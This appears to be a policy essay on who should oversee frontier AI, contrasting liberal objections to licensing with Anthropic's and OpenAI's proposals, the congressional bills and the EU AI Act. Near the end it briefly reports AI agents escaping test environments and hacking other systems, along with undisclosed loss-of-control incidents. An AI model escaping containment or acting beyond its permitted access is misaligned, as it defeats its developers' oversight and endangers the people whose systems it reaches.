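In mid-2023 a group of researchers, many of them connected to OpenAI and Google, proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly a licence to deploy or develop them. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) began as a critical review of their paper. In it, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, argues that such rules would concentrate power even if everyone involved meant well.

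Howard argues that a frontier model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, and nobody can make one that is impossible to misuse. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a narrow service, as OpenAI already did by offering a chat window onto GPT-4 and keeping the model file private. People inside the company still have full access. They can retrain the model for new tasks, study and alter its internal workings, and use it to build a successor faster than outsiders could. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in the world, everyone who wants money or power will try to get the same access. Some will train their own model, which Howard thought in 2023 might cost about $100 million. Others will steal a copy, bribe someone for one, or look for jobs in the companies or in the government departments that decide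 who gets access.

A licence would make those government jobs far more valuable. Howard writes that the unelected board with the final say over who may build the most advanced AI could become the most powerful group in the world. He also thought the board would have to monitor private computers, because gamers own the same kind of chips that train models and could link them over the internet. Yo Shavit, an AI policy expert whom Howard quotes, concluded that exhaustive enforcement through chips would mean policing how citizens use their own computers, and that this would be ethically unacceptable.

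A rule that covers only frontier models needs less surveillance than Howard feared, because the leading developers of 2026 rely on very large data centres, which an inspector can find without searching anybody's home. But a rule meant to permanently prevent anyone from having AI with a particular ability would need more surveillance each year, as the cost of training such a model fell.

In his central argument, Howard compares two futures. If AI progress stalls, the rules will have been unnecessary and will have given a few firms a valuable market, which he calls a shame but one "we can live with". If AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, the rules will have put it in very few hands, so they would do the most damage in the case their supporters want them for.

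Howard thought there was time to wait and learn, and cited Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer, who put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. That forecast now looks too low. By June 2026, Amodei was describing models that had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Fast progress undermines Howard's advice to wait, but it strengthens his warning about concentration because that warning assumes AI will become very powerful.

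Howard wants three things instead of a licence: open models, rules for high-risk uses, and disclosure whenever someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. If DNA printers could help someone make a pathogen, he would secure the printers, which he thinks is a smaller and less invasive job than restricting the world's computers. He also expects most people with full access to AI to use it to create and protect. This is plausible for software, where a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it, but less so for biology. Amodei warns that attackers there have a strong advantage over defenders, and a vaccine takes longer to distribute than a software update.

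Power can also become concentrated without licensing, if a company keeps its best model to itself. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, makes this point in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. He expects the gap between the models that laboratories use internally and those they release to widen by default. Rejecting a licensing board would not close that gap, so Howard's argument counts against licensing but doesn't show that an unregulated industry would share its models.

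### Vague words in the hands of a later government

Patel wrote about the danger from the state in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* in March 2026, after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He argues that rulers are held in check because some of the people who carry out their orders refuse. East German border guards did not shoot the crowds at the Berlin Wall in 1989, and a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, did not pass on a warning of an American missile attack because he judged it to be false. Patel expects AI systems to make up 99% of the workforce within 20 years, including soldiers and police. If they obey every order, that check on rulers disappears.

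AI also removes the staff shortage that has limited surveillance. Patel estimates the cost of having a model watch all of America's roughly 100 million security cameras. If the model examines one frame from each camera every ten seconds, and each frame takes 1,000 tokens (the units by which developers charge for text and images), it processes about 3.2 billion tokens per camera in a year. At ten cents per million tokens, monitoring one camera costs about $315 a year, and monitoring all of them costs about $30 billion. Patel assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold each year, so two years later the annual cost would be about $300 million.

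He adds that the law already permits much of this, because Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a bank, phone company or email provider. That is too sweeping, since the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). But the government can still buy large amounts of personal data without a warrant, and Amodei also wants Congress to end that practice.

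Patel objects to an AI regulator mostly because he thinks terms such as "catastrophic risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk" could mean whatever a government wanted. An official could call a model manipulative for telling users that the administration's tariffs are a mistake, a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance, or an autonomy risk for having its own sense of right and wrong. Patel cites as a precedent the Patriot Act of 2001, which let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency used that word, with a secret court's approval, to justify collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

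This matters more for some terms than for others. An official's opinion about tariffs would have little effect on a test of whether a model can break into a defended network. "Loss of control", another of the four risks for which Amodei wants mandatory tests, is much closer to what Patel fears, because an official could present a model's refusal to obey as evidence of it. Amodei would let the government block models only over those four risks and would add protections against political favouritism, but his essay doesn't give the details of those protections.

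Patel points out that the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with two laws that have nothing to do with AI: a 2018 power meant to keep parts from the Chinese company Huawei out of military equipment, and the Defense Production Act of 1950. He infers that a law written specifically for AI would be an even better weapon. But the same facts also show that the absence of an AI law gives a company little protection.

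Patel accepts that regulation could help laboratories that want to take precautions but fear losing ground to less careful rivals, and that some regulation is probably inevitable. But he says he doesn't know how to design it without tempting a government to seize control. In the meantime, he would ban specific destructive uses of AI that would be unacceptable if a human did them, such as cyberattacks. He also wants laws that restrict the government's own use of AI, which neither a licensing requirement nor a ban on licensing would do.

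Others who shared his alarm about the Pentagon still want more oversight. Wiblin, a podcast host who had called for oversight for years, faced the charge that people who once asked for government control could not now complain about it. He replied that someone can support a fire chief's power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes. This answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it would reassure a follower of Pettit only if the city had some way to stop the chief.

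### When a ban on release restricts speech

Liberals have a separate argument based on free speech. American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order or licensing rule that prevents people from publishing something, is unconstitutional. English printers worked under such a rule until 1695 and needed official permission to publish. Punishment after publication is different, because a newspaper that libels someone may have to pay damages, but only after its readers have seen the article and a court has judged it.

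The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool extended this principle to electronic media in 1983, and Law & Liberty's *AI in a Free Society* applies his guidelines to AI. Under these guidelines, anyone may publish at will, and the law acts only after the fact. Courts have been slower than Pool to extend full protection to new media.

Film is the clearest example. In 1915 the Supreme Court treated cinema as a business like any other and allowed Ohio to censor films before they were shown. It changed its mind in 1952, in *Burstyn v. Wilson*, after New York banned a film as "sacrilegious". In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court overturned the conviction of a cinema manager who had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The censors conceded that they would have approved it. States could still review films in advance, but only if the censor went to court and proved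 that the law did not protect the film, any ban before the judgment was brief, and the court decided promptly.

The question arose again over computer code in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program and the government required a licence because it classed such software as a munition. Mark and Scher (2025) use his case in *Governing AI R&D* to assess how courts might treat AI. A district court held in 1996 that his source code, which programmers write and read, was speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but did not extend the protection to object code, which only instructs a machine. The appeals court then withdrew its ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein's victory is therefore not a binding precedent.

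The closest legal parallel to the fear of AI catastrophe dates from 1979. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and Judge Robert Warren forbade publication. He reasoned that wrongly allowing the article could contribute to nuclear annihilation, which would be worse than wrongly curtailing the magazine's freedom to publish. About six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with similar information. The government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on the ban, and the magazine published its article.

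Both sides of the AI dispute can use this story. It suggests that a judge will stop publication if the danger looks great enough, but also that a ban works only while nobody else has the same information. For an AI model, that period may be a matter of months.

Mark and Scher, who favour restrictions on dangerous AI, think a court would treat a research paper differently from the model itself. A paper that explains a training method is speech, so a government order to keep it secret would be what they call a classic prior restraint, lawful only if the paper poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The model file (the weights) is more like object code, and they think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect it. Even if it does, they expect courts to accept a licensing scheme with proper procedures as an "administrative" prior restraint. The film cases suggest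 that those procedures would have to include a deadline for the agency's decision and a quick appeal. A law that kept every model off the market until an agency acted, without either safeguard, would be the easiest to challenge.

Supporters of oversight reply more broadly that a model is a tool as well as a form of expression. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A model that breaks into a hospital's computers is a stronger case for the same treatment. And if a model is a general-purpose device, as Howard himself insists, a limit on who may have one looks less like censorship.

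The distinction is harder to draw when a model's main product is language. An agency that blocks a model for its skill at hacking is judging a function, but if it blocks one for being too persuasive, or for spreading what officials regard as misinformation, it is judging what people may read. Howard cites the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who list control over the boundaries of acceptable speech among the dangers of letting only a handful of companies build advanced AI. The free-speech argument is therefore weak against narrow tests for cyberattacks but strong against the broader powers that worry Patel.

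### Companies as unaccountable powers

Pettit's theory gives liberals no reason to prefer companies to governments. He calls domination by the state *imperium* and domination by private persons *dominium*, and he wants protection from both. A company that decides alone who may use a vital technology, on terms it can change without notice, would fit his definition of a dominating power. If several such companies control frontier AI, non-domination may require the public to control them.

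Patel himself notes that AI developers write the documents that set their models' values and character, and that those models may one day do most of the work in the army and the civil service. Citizens have no vote on these documents. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the armed forces. Wiblin reports that Luckey argued even a contract term against targeting innocent civilians would give a company a say in who counts as a civilian.

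The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks governments will not tolerate such companies for long. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, he calls conflict between Anthropic and the US government inevitable because AI models will eventually be powerful enough to provoke it. Patel quotes Thompson's comparison with a private company that developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the military. He also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called it insane to let a start-up develop superintelligence.

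Patel answers that a nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI resembles industrialisation, which changed the whole economy. Industrialisation also produced chemical weapons and bombers, and free societies restricted those weapons without taking control of every factory. He agrees that the Pentagon may refuse a supplier's terms, and says he would probably have refused Anthropic's. Wiblin similarly argues that democracy entitles elected leaders to decide on national security, but does not oblige a private company to sell them whatever they want or face ruin.

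Patel's answer depends on several companies having capable models. The government can then buy from a rival, and users can choose the model whose values suit them. He agrees that private control would be unacceptable if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers. Competition protects customers better than it protects other people. A customer who dislikes a company's terms can leave, but someone whose employer or government uses the company's model against them cannot, so they need a law and a court to protect them.

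State power has so far been more dangerous than corporate power. Shklar recognised many sources of social oppression, but thought none as deadly as the agents of a modern state, who have unique means of force and persuasion. A government can imprison people, which is a graver harm than a company cutting off a customer. AI could narrow this difference if it gave companies comparable means of force or persuasion.

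Amodei takes that possibility seriously. He recalls the East India Company, which took on some functions of a state, and writes that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to governments or companies, so he wants checks on both. To restrain the state, he would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. For such weapons used elsewhere, one of his options is to give judges or a legal panel an off switch. He would also give anyone facing legal or regulatory action access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government is using in that action. That right would partly address Howard's fear by giving the weaker side better tools.

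For companies, Amodei proposes regulation and more internal separation of powers. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. But Anthropic designed the trust itself, and a court would be more useful to a citizen who wants to contest one of the company's decisions.

Moving decisions from a few firms to one agency reduces domination only if citizens, judges and legislators can control the agency better than they now control the firms. Public control also doesn't require a power to block models. Patel's later essay argues that laboratories should operate as utilities, which implies a duty to supply the public. A law imposing that duty would widen access, whereas a licence narrows it.

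### The quarrel among classical liberals

Dean Ball, the advocate of private certification, has become the focus of a dispute over whether a classical liberal can support any regulation of AI development. He worked on AI policy in the Trump administration and helped write its AI Action Plan. In 2026 he and Ben Buchanan, his counterpart under President Biden, published a *New York Times* article calling for guardrails against catastrophic risk. According to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*, many of Ball's former allies, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, denounced him as a turncoat.

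Ball defended himself in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*. He says he opposes nearly all AI regulation, including rules on algorithmic discrimination and any pause in development, and he is sceptical that AI will wipe out humanity. He makes an exception for catastrophes that people might cause by misusing AI, because defence against such attacks is one of the reasons for having a state and he doubts that the threat of lawsuits would prevent them. If an attacker used Anthropic's model to do $5 trillion of damage, the company, which he valued at $800 billion, would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full, so liability for the remaining $4.2 trillion gives it no extra reason to be careful. This is a serious problem for libertarians who rely on liability to put a price on catastrophic risk.

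Ball's most important reason is that he expects national security officials, once they understand what frontier models can do, to try to keep the technology for themselves and whomever they trust. He thinks libertarians who deny the danger will at best delay this. He wants to define a narrow role for the state before officials claim a broader one, and he quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who wants governments to have some control "but not too much control".

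Cowen wrote in *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that the United States already has a kind of "off the books" regulation, in which the major companies keep national security officials informed of their progress. If he is right, the alternative to a statute is an informal relationship with few written limits. That should worry anyone who shares Shklar's or Pettit's concerns, even if every official involved has behaved well so far.

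Compact's criticism of Ball comes from outside classical liberalism. It argues that leaving AI companies alone also amounts to a top-down project to remake society, which classical liberals distrust. Leaders of the industry themselves warn that their technology may create a permanent underclass. Many in the industry have also read the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has made a case for strong global policing of dangerous technologies and described a possible "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Ball replied that he does not expect a singleton. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which people mostly had no say in and which turned out for the better, though he thinks a reasonable person at the time might have opposed it. His reply leaves open how much say people should have this time. Compact relies on predictions from people in the industry, which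 do not establish that AI will concentrate power as much as a singleton would.

Ball and Patel fear the same outcome but disagree more directly about what to do. Patel expects officials to stretch any law about AI, while Ball expects them to take more power if there isn't one. The Pentagon's actions against Anthropic support both views, since officials stretched old laws without needing a new one. A reader of Ball's essay worried that even a light review of models before release could become full control under a later administration. Ball proposes private certifiers to make this harder, but his plan would still need a statute with limits that judges are willing to enforce against the government.

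## The case for expert oversight with power to block

Ball's worry that a bankrupt developer could not pay for a catastrophe is part of an older argument about when lawsuits are enough to keep people safe. Safety advocates use the same argument to go further than Ball and call for a public authority that can stop a dangerous model before it hurts anyone.

### When lawsuits deter too little

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A firm that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. Regulation requires the firm to take precautions whether or not any harm has happened. Shavell argued that four factors decide which works better.

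1. **Knowledge.** If a firm knows more than officials about the risk and the cost of reducing it, liability does better because it leaves the decision to the firm.
2. **Ability to pay.** A firm that could cause more harm than it can pay for will treat the harm as smaller than it is.
3. **The chance of a lawsuit.** Victims may not know who harmed them, or each may have lost too little to sue.
4. **Administrative cost.** A court has work to do only when somebody sues, whereas a regulator must also inspect firms that would never have hurt anyone.

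Shavell thought that knowledge and administrative cost usually favour liability, and that the other two factors favour regulation. He concluded that the best policy often uses both. A city does this when it makes a nightclub install fire exits and still lets the victims of a fire sue the owner.

The second factor matters most for frontier AI. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so a precaution that costs $3 billion and removes the risk is worth taking. But the firm cannot lose more than the $100 billion it is worth, so its expected liability is only 1% of that, or $1 billion. If its owners care only about money, they will skip the precaution. Higher damages would not change their decision, because the firm could not pay those either.

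In general, a firm of this kind takes a precaution only if it costs less than *p* × min(*H*, *W*), where *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* is its size and *W* is what the firm is worth. Society would want the precaution whenever it costs less than *p* × *H*. The firm in the example would have to be worth more than $300 billion before liability gave it a reason to spend the $3 billion. If victims could trace only half of such disasters to the model responsible, that figure would rise to $600 billion.

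Some developers are already worth more than that. Using Ball's figure of $800 billion for Anthropic, the expected liability would be $8 billion, and the company would buy the precaution. The argument is therefore strongest for harms several times larger than the value of the biggest firms, and for smaller firms that reach the same capability months later with much less to lose. A legislature could require developers to carry insurance, which would give even small firms a reason to be careful, but insurers would face the shortage of data that Lorica described.

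Two of Shavell's factors also look different for AI than for most industries. Administrative cost is normally a reason to prefer courts, but an AI agency would supervise only about five companies. The other factor is knowledge. Developers know their own models best, which supports the libertarian side, but Shavell allowed for an exception where understanding a risk takes research or expertise that no single firm has enough reason to pay for. OpenAI makes a similar point in its June 2026 proposal for a federal law, arguing that only the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and specialists in biological and nuclear defence. The Institute for Security and Technology reprinted the proposal with a critical commentary, which accepts this point but adds that agencies do not yet have a workable way to share such material with the people who test models.

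Amodei wants both regulation and liability. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei would keep companies liable whenever they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every AI regulation. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and thinks Anthropic is far too relaxed, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

### The race between developers

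The example left out competitors. Suppose the precaution takes three months, and rivals use the time to release their own models and win $10 billion of business. The precaution would then cost the careful firm $13 billion. Even a company worth $800 billion would skip it, because its expected liability is only $8 billion. Society loses little of the $10 billion in lost business, because most of it goes to other firms. If a law made every developer take the same precaution, nobody would lose customers by waiting, and the cost to each would fall back to about $3 billion.

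In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes this as a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. He founded Anthropic partly in the hope of starting a race in the other direction. He explains how that is supposed to work in a sequel published in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

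Amodei no longer thinks this is enough. He warns that even if most companies operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's method of leading by example requires it to stay near the front, which makes its rivals hurry. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

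Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 until at least January to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. The delay of about six weeks gives some idea of how far caution can set a developer back, since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei's essay as reported by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The companies could try to slow down together, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need government support.

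The race argument is a reason to bind every frontier developer to a precaution, but it does not help decide which precaution to require, because a bad rule that applies to everyone also leaves nobody at a disadvantage. If everyone waits three months, users lose three months of whatever good the models would have done, which is the loss libertarians emphasise. An American law also does not bind developers in China. Amodei would respond by restricting China's access to advanced chips, chip-making equipment and foreign data centres, and by protecting American models from theft. But he puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, which limits how much the United States could slow down alone without losing it.

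### Evidence that stays inside the companies

Courts and customers can respond only to what they know about. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund complained to Senate leaders that the public and lawmakers lack meaningful insight into what the most advanced models can do and whether companies keep their own safety promises. In its letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition also said companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

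A near miss of that kind may give no one a reason to sue, even though it may be the best available warning of something worse. The company has the records and has commercial reasons to keep them private. The coalition therefore wants the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

Tosin Akintola, a critic of regulation, points out in the libertarian magazine Reason that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's AI research in November 2026. METR noted that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Akintola offers this as proof that Anthropic doesn't follow its own advice, but it also supports the case for expert oversight, because it shows how little an outsider can check when the company decides what to publish.

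A legislature could let officials inspect everything and still leave the decision to release with the company. Advocates also want officials to be able to block a release, in case an inspector finds a serious danger and the company, under pressure from its rivals, decides to go ahead anyway.

### The 2023 blueprint

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, was the first detailed version of this case to attract wide attention, and Jeremy Howard attacked its proposal the same year. The paper gave three reasons why ordinary product regulation would struggle with frontier models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once people have access to it. Dangerous abilities also spread, because others copy, steal or reproduce the model.

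They proposed that experts develop safety standards, that developers register and report to the government so officials know about upcoming systems, and that some authority make developers comply. The initial standards would cover risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny, a release decision based on the assessment, and monitoring afterwards. For enforcement, they considered giving a supervisory authority the power to penalise violations, and requiring the licence that Howard opposed.

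The reporting part has since become law in California, New York and Illinois. The dispute in 2026 is mostly about enforcement, and the main proposals differ in who would make the final decision.

| Proposal or law | Who decides | By what criterion | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | An agency, relying on independent evaluators | One of four listed violations, including a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A court; in one version only a court can order the remedy |
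| Amodei's principles (November 2026) | The government, after compulsory tests | "Unacceptable risk to the public" | Left to a "well-defined administrative process" |
| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | The developer, after a compulsory federal evaluation | The developer's own judgement of "severe risk", which the blueprint does not define | Nobody before release; courts after harm |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Whether the model is dangerous, without binding federal safety standards | Federal courts |
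| MONITOR Act | The new regulator, which must approve each release of an advanced model | Whether the model qualifies for approval | Federal courts |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Commerce Secretary, with government evaluators | Government safety standards, and whether the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Federal courts |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Compliance with the Act, and systemic risk | The EU's courts |

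The entries for the three bills reflect general American law. Unless Congress provides otherwise, a company can ask a federal court to set aside an agency's final decision as arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers.

### Anthropic's proposals

Amodei takes the Federal Aviation Administration as his model. The agency requires aircraft to pass technical tests before they carry passengers, and it can ground them later if they prove unsafe. The framework that Anthropic (2026) released with his June essay describes in detail the protections against political favouritism that the essay only mentions.

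The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial conditions exclude universities and most start-ups. Covered developers would test their models for the four risks in Amodei's essay, publish a risk report at least every six months, and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

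The developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted report, work with the developer's most capable models, and publish a review stating whether it disagrees with the developer's conclusions. Since companies would be tempted to choose a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, especially when the stakes are high.

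In Anthropic's main option for stopping unsafe models, the agency could act if it found one of these violations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent enough, or not qualified.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

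The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use.

Anthropic lists three ways to restrain the agency, and legislators could combine them. The first would require the agency to sue for any remedy. It could issue temporary orders against imminent dangers, but these would lapse unless a court upheld them. The second would let the agency act only on the four violations, and not on its own assessment of risk. The third would require it to treat equally capable models alike and give developers a fast appeal.

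These limits address much of what liberals fear. An official who disliked a company's politics could act against it only if an evaluator had made an adverse finding, or if the company or its evaluator had failed to do what the law requires. But forbidding the agency to judge risk for itself gives the evaluator's judgement much more weight, and voters have even less control over a private evaluator than over an agency. The restriction would also prevent the agency from acting if intelligence officers learned of a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed.

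A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October would restrain officials even more. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes the leaked version that Politico published. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI.

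The court procedure resembles the one the Supreme Court required of film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland*, so a liberal might welcome it. Safety advocates were furious. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the bill required judges to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. A balanced bill would keep independent court review and require judges to weigh both. Hashim attributes the draft to a company that wanted protection after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the language on state laws was imprecise and that the company would revise it.

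Amodei's November essay goes much further than the October draft. He says federal law should be mainly a floor, leaving states free to be stricter in most areas. He would also let the government block companies from training frontier models or using them internally, as well as releasing them. A release test cannot prevent damage that a model does while its developer is still testing it, as had already happened in the breach at Hugging Face.

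For the same reason, he wants evaluators to work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. They would examine both the finished models and how the company trains and controls them. His precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic adopted the idea voluntarily in September.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) replies that supervisors can do this in banks only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He expects that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk will soon apply for a job at the company. If the industry pays evaluators as well as its engineers, the evaluators depend on the firms they are supposed to check. Karpf compares that arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting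 firm that approved Enron's books.

Amodei's November principles meet the first objection by making the scheme compulsory. Senator Adam Schiff, the sponsor of the MONITOR Act, made the same demand in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), arguing that Congress had already failed once by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. The salary problem is harder to solve, and it applies to government evaluators too, because few public agencies can match the $400,000 that Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise for entry-level jobs. Anthropic suggests in its framework a common industry fund and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a developer. These measures would help with independence but would not close the pay gap.

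Amodei's last two principles concern speed. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors without human involvement. One way would be a legal waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. According to Parekh, Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days. If a developer normally produced a new model every four months, a 90-day wait would let each model help with only the last month of work on its successor, unless the developer extended the schedule.

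Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). During the wait, its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work. A law with the same exception would need someone to decide which research counts as safety work, and methods that make models more reliable often make them more useful too.

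The other principle would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh summarises it as a set of capability thresholds that a model could not pass without matching gains in safety and security. Whoever ran such a system would need to measure capabilities as well as safety and security. Of Amodei's proposals, this one would come closest to the central direction of an industry, which Hayek thought no authority could manage, though it would limit the pace of development without choosing what companies build.

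### OpenAI's blueprint and the bills in Congress

OpenAI agrees that a federal evaluation should be compulsory before a model's release, but it would not let the evaluator block the release. Its blueprint assigns the evaluation to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and lets the developer release the model if CAISI misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had enough staff and equipment to keep up. A developer could also release a model after an alarming result, though it would risk a lawsuit if something went wrong.

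This arrangement gives an official very little power to punish a company and would produce information that buyers and courts could use. But it relies heavily on liability, so it has the problem Shavell described of firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. OpenAI's blueprint would give companies no blanket protection from lawsuits over severe harm, but it states this as a principle and leaves the details to Congress.

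The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. The Institute warns that Congress could do that on the first day, while CAISI might need years to work out how to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. In the meantime, companies would be free of the state laws without a working replacement.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most of the three bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it in July, with Lori Trahan among the sponsors. That version would have set uniform national standards and placed heavier duties on larger developers, including independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte, a Republican,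 has not formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it lets the government block models but sets no binding safety standards for judging them. Congress thus avoids writing standards too early, but companies have less basis for predicting or contesting a decision.

MONITOR's main weakness is that, as with any approval requirement, a slow regulator would cause delays. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already treats advanced models. If they are right, the industry already faces informal licensing, and the bill would put that practice into a statute that companies could read and cite in court.

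SAFE is the strictest. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to maintain a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would help victims when an AI agent breaks into a computer system on its own initiative, since they might otherwise struggle to prove the developer was careless.

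Most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long, but the Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost immediately. For more than a year, the government would have its most drastic power without the testing system and standards meant to guide it. This is the reverse of the sequence the Institute warned about in OpenAI's blueprint, and it should worry liberals more than the finished system would.

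None of the three is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission already has the power to block AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the European Union and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Under the AI Act, developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model, but the Commission can demand documents and access, ask the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, and restrict or recall the model if necessary.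 A company can challenge the decision before the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time against leading American developers. Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. In October The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* noted that some lawyers think the Commission has no authority over these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research and testing. If they are right, the Act leaves out models that have not been released, which Amodei wants American law to cover. The outcome will also give some evidence of whether a regulator that can impose real penalties can get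 information that companies do not volunteer.

### Undefined risk and an interested advocate

In Reason, Akintola mainly objects that Amodei never defines the "unacceptable risk" that would justify blocking a model. Akintola says the Trump administration had already arbitrarily and secretly decided to block frontier models, including Anthropic's, and that Amodei now wants the government to be the final judge of which models reach the market. Akintola also calls the framework anticompetitive. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (National Review, 2026) similarly stresses that Amodei is asking Congress to impose his own proposals on every frontier company, and describes their reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

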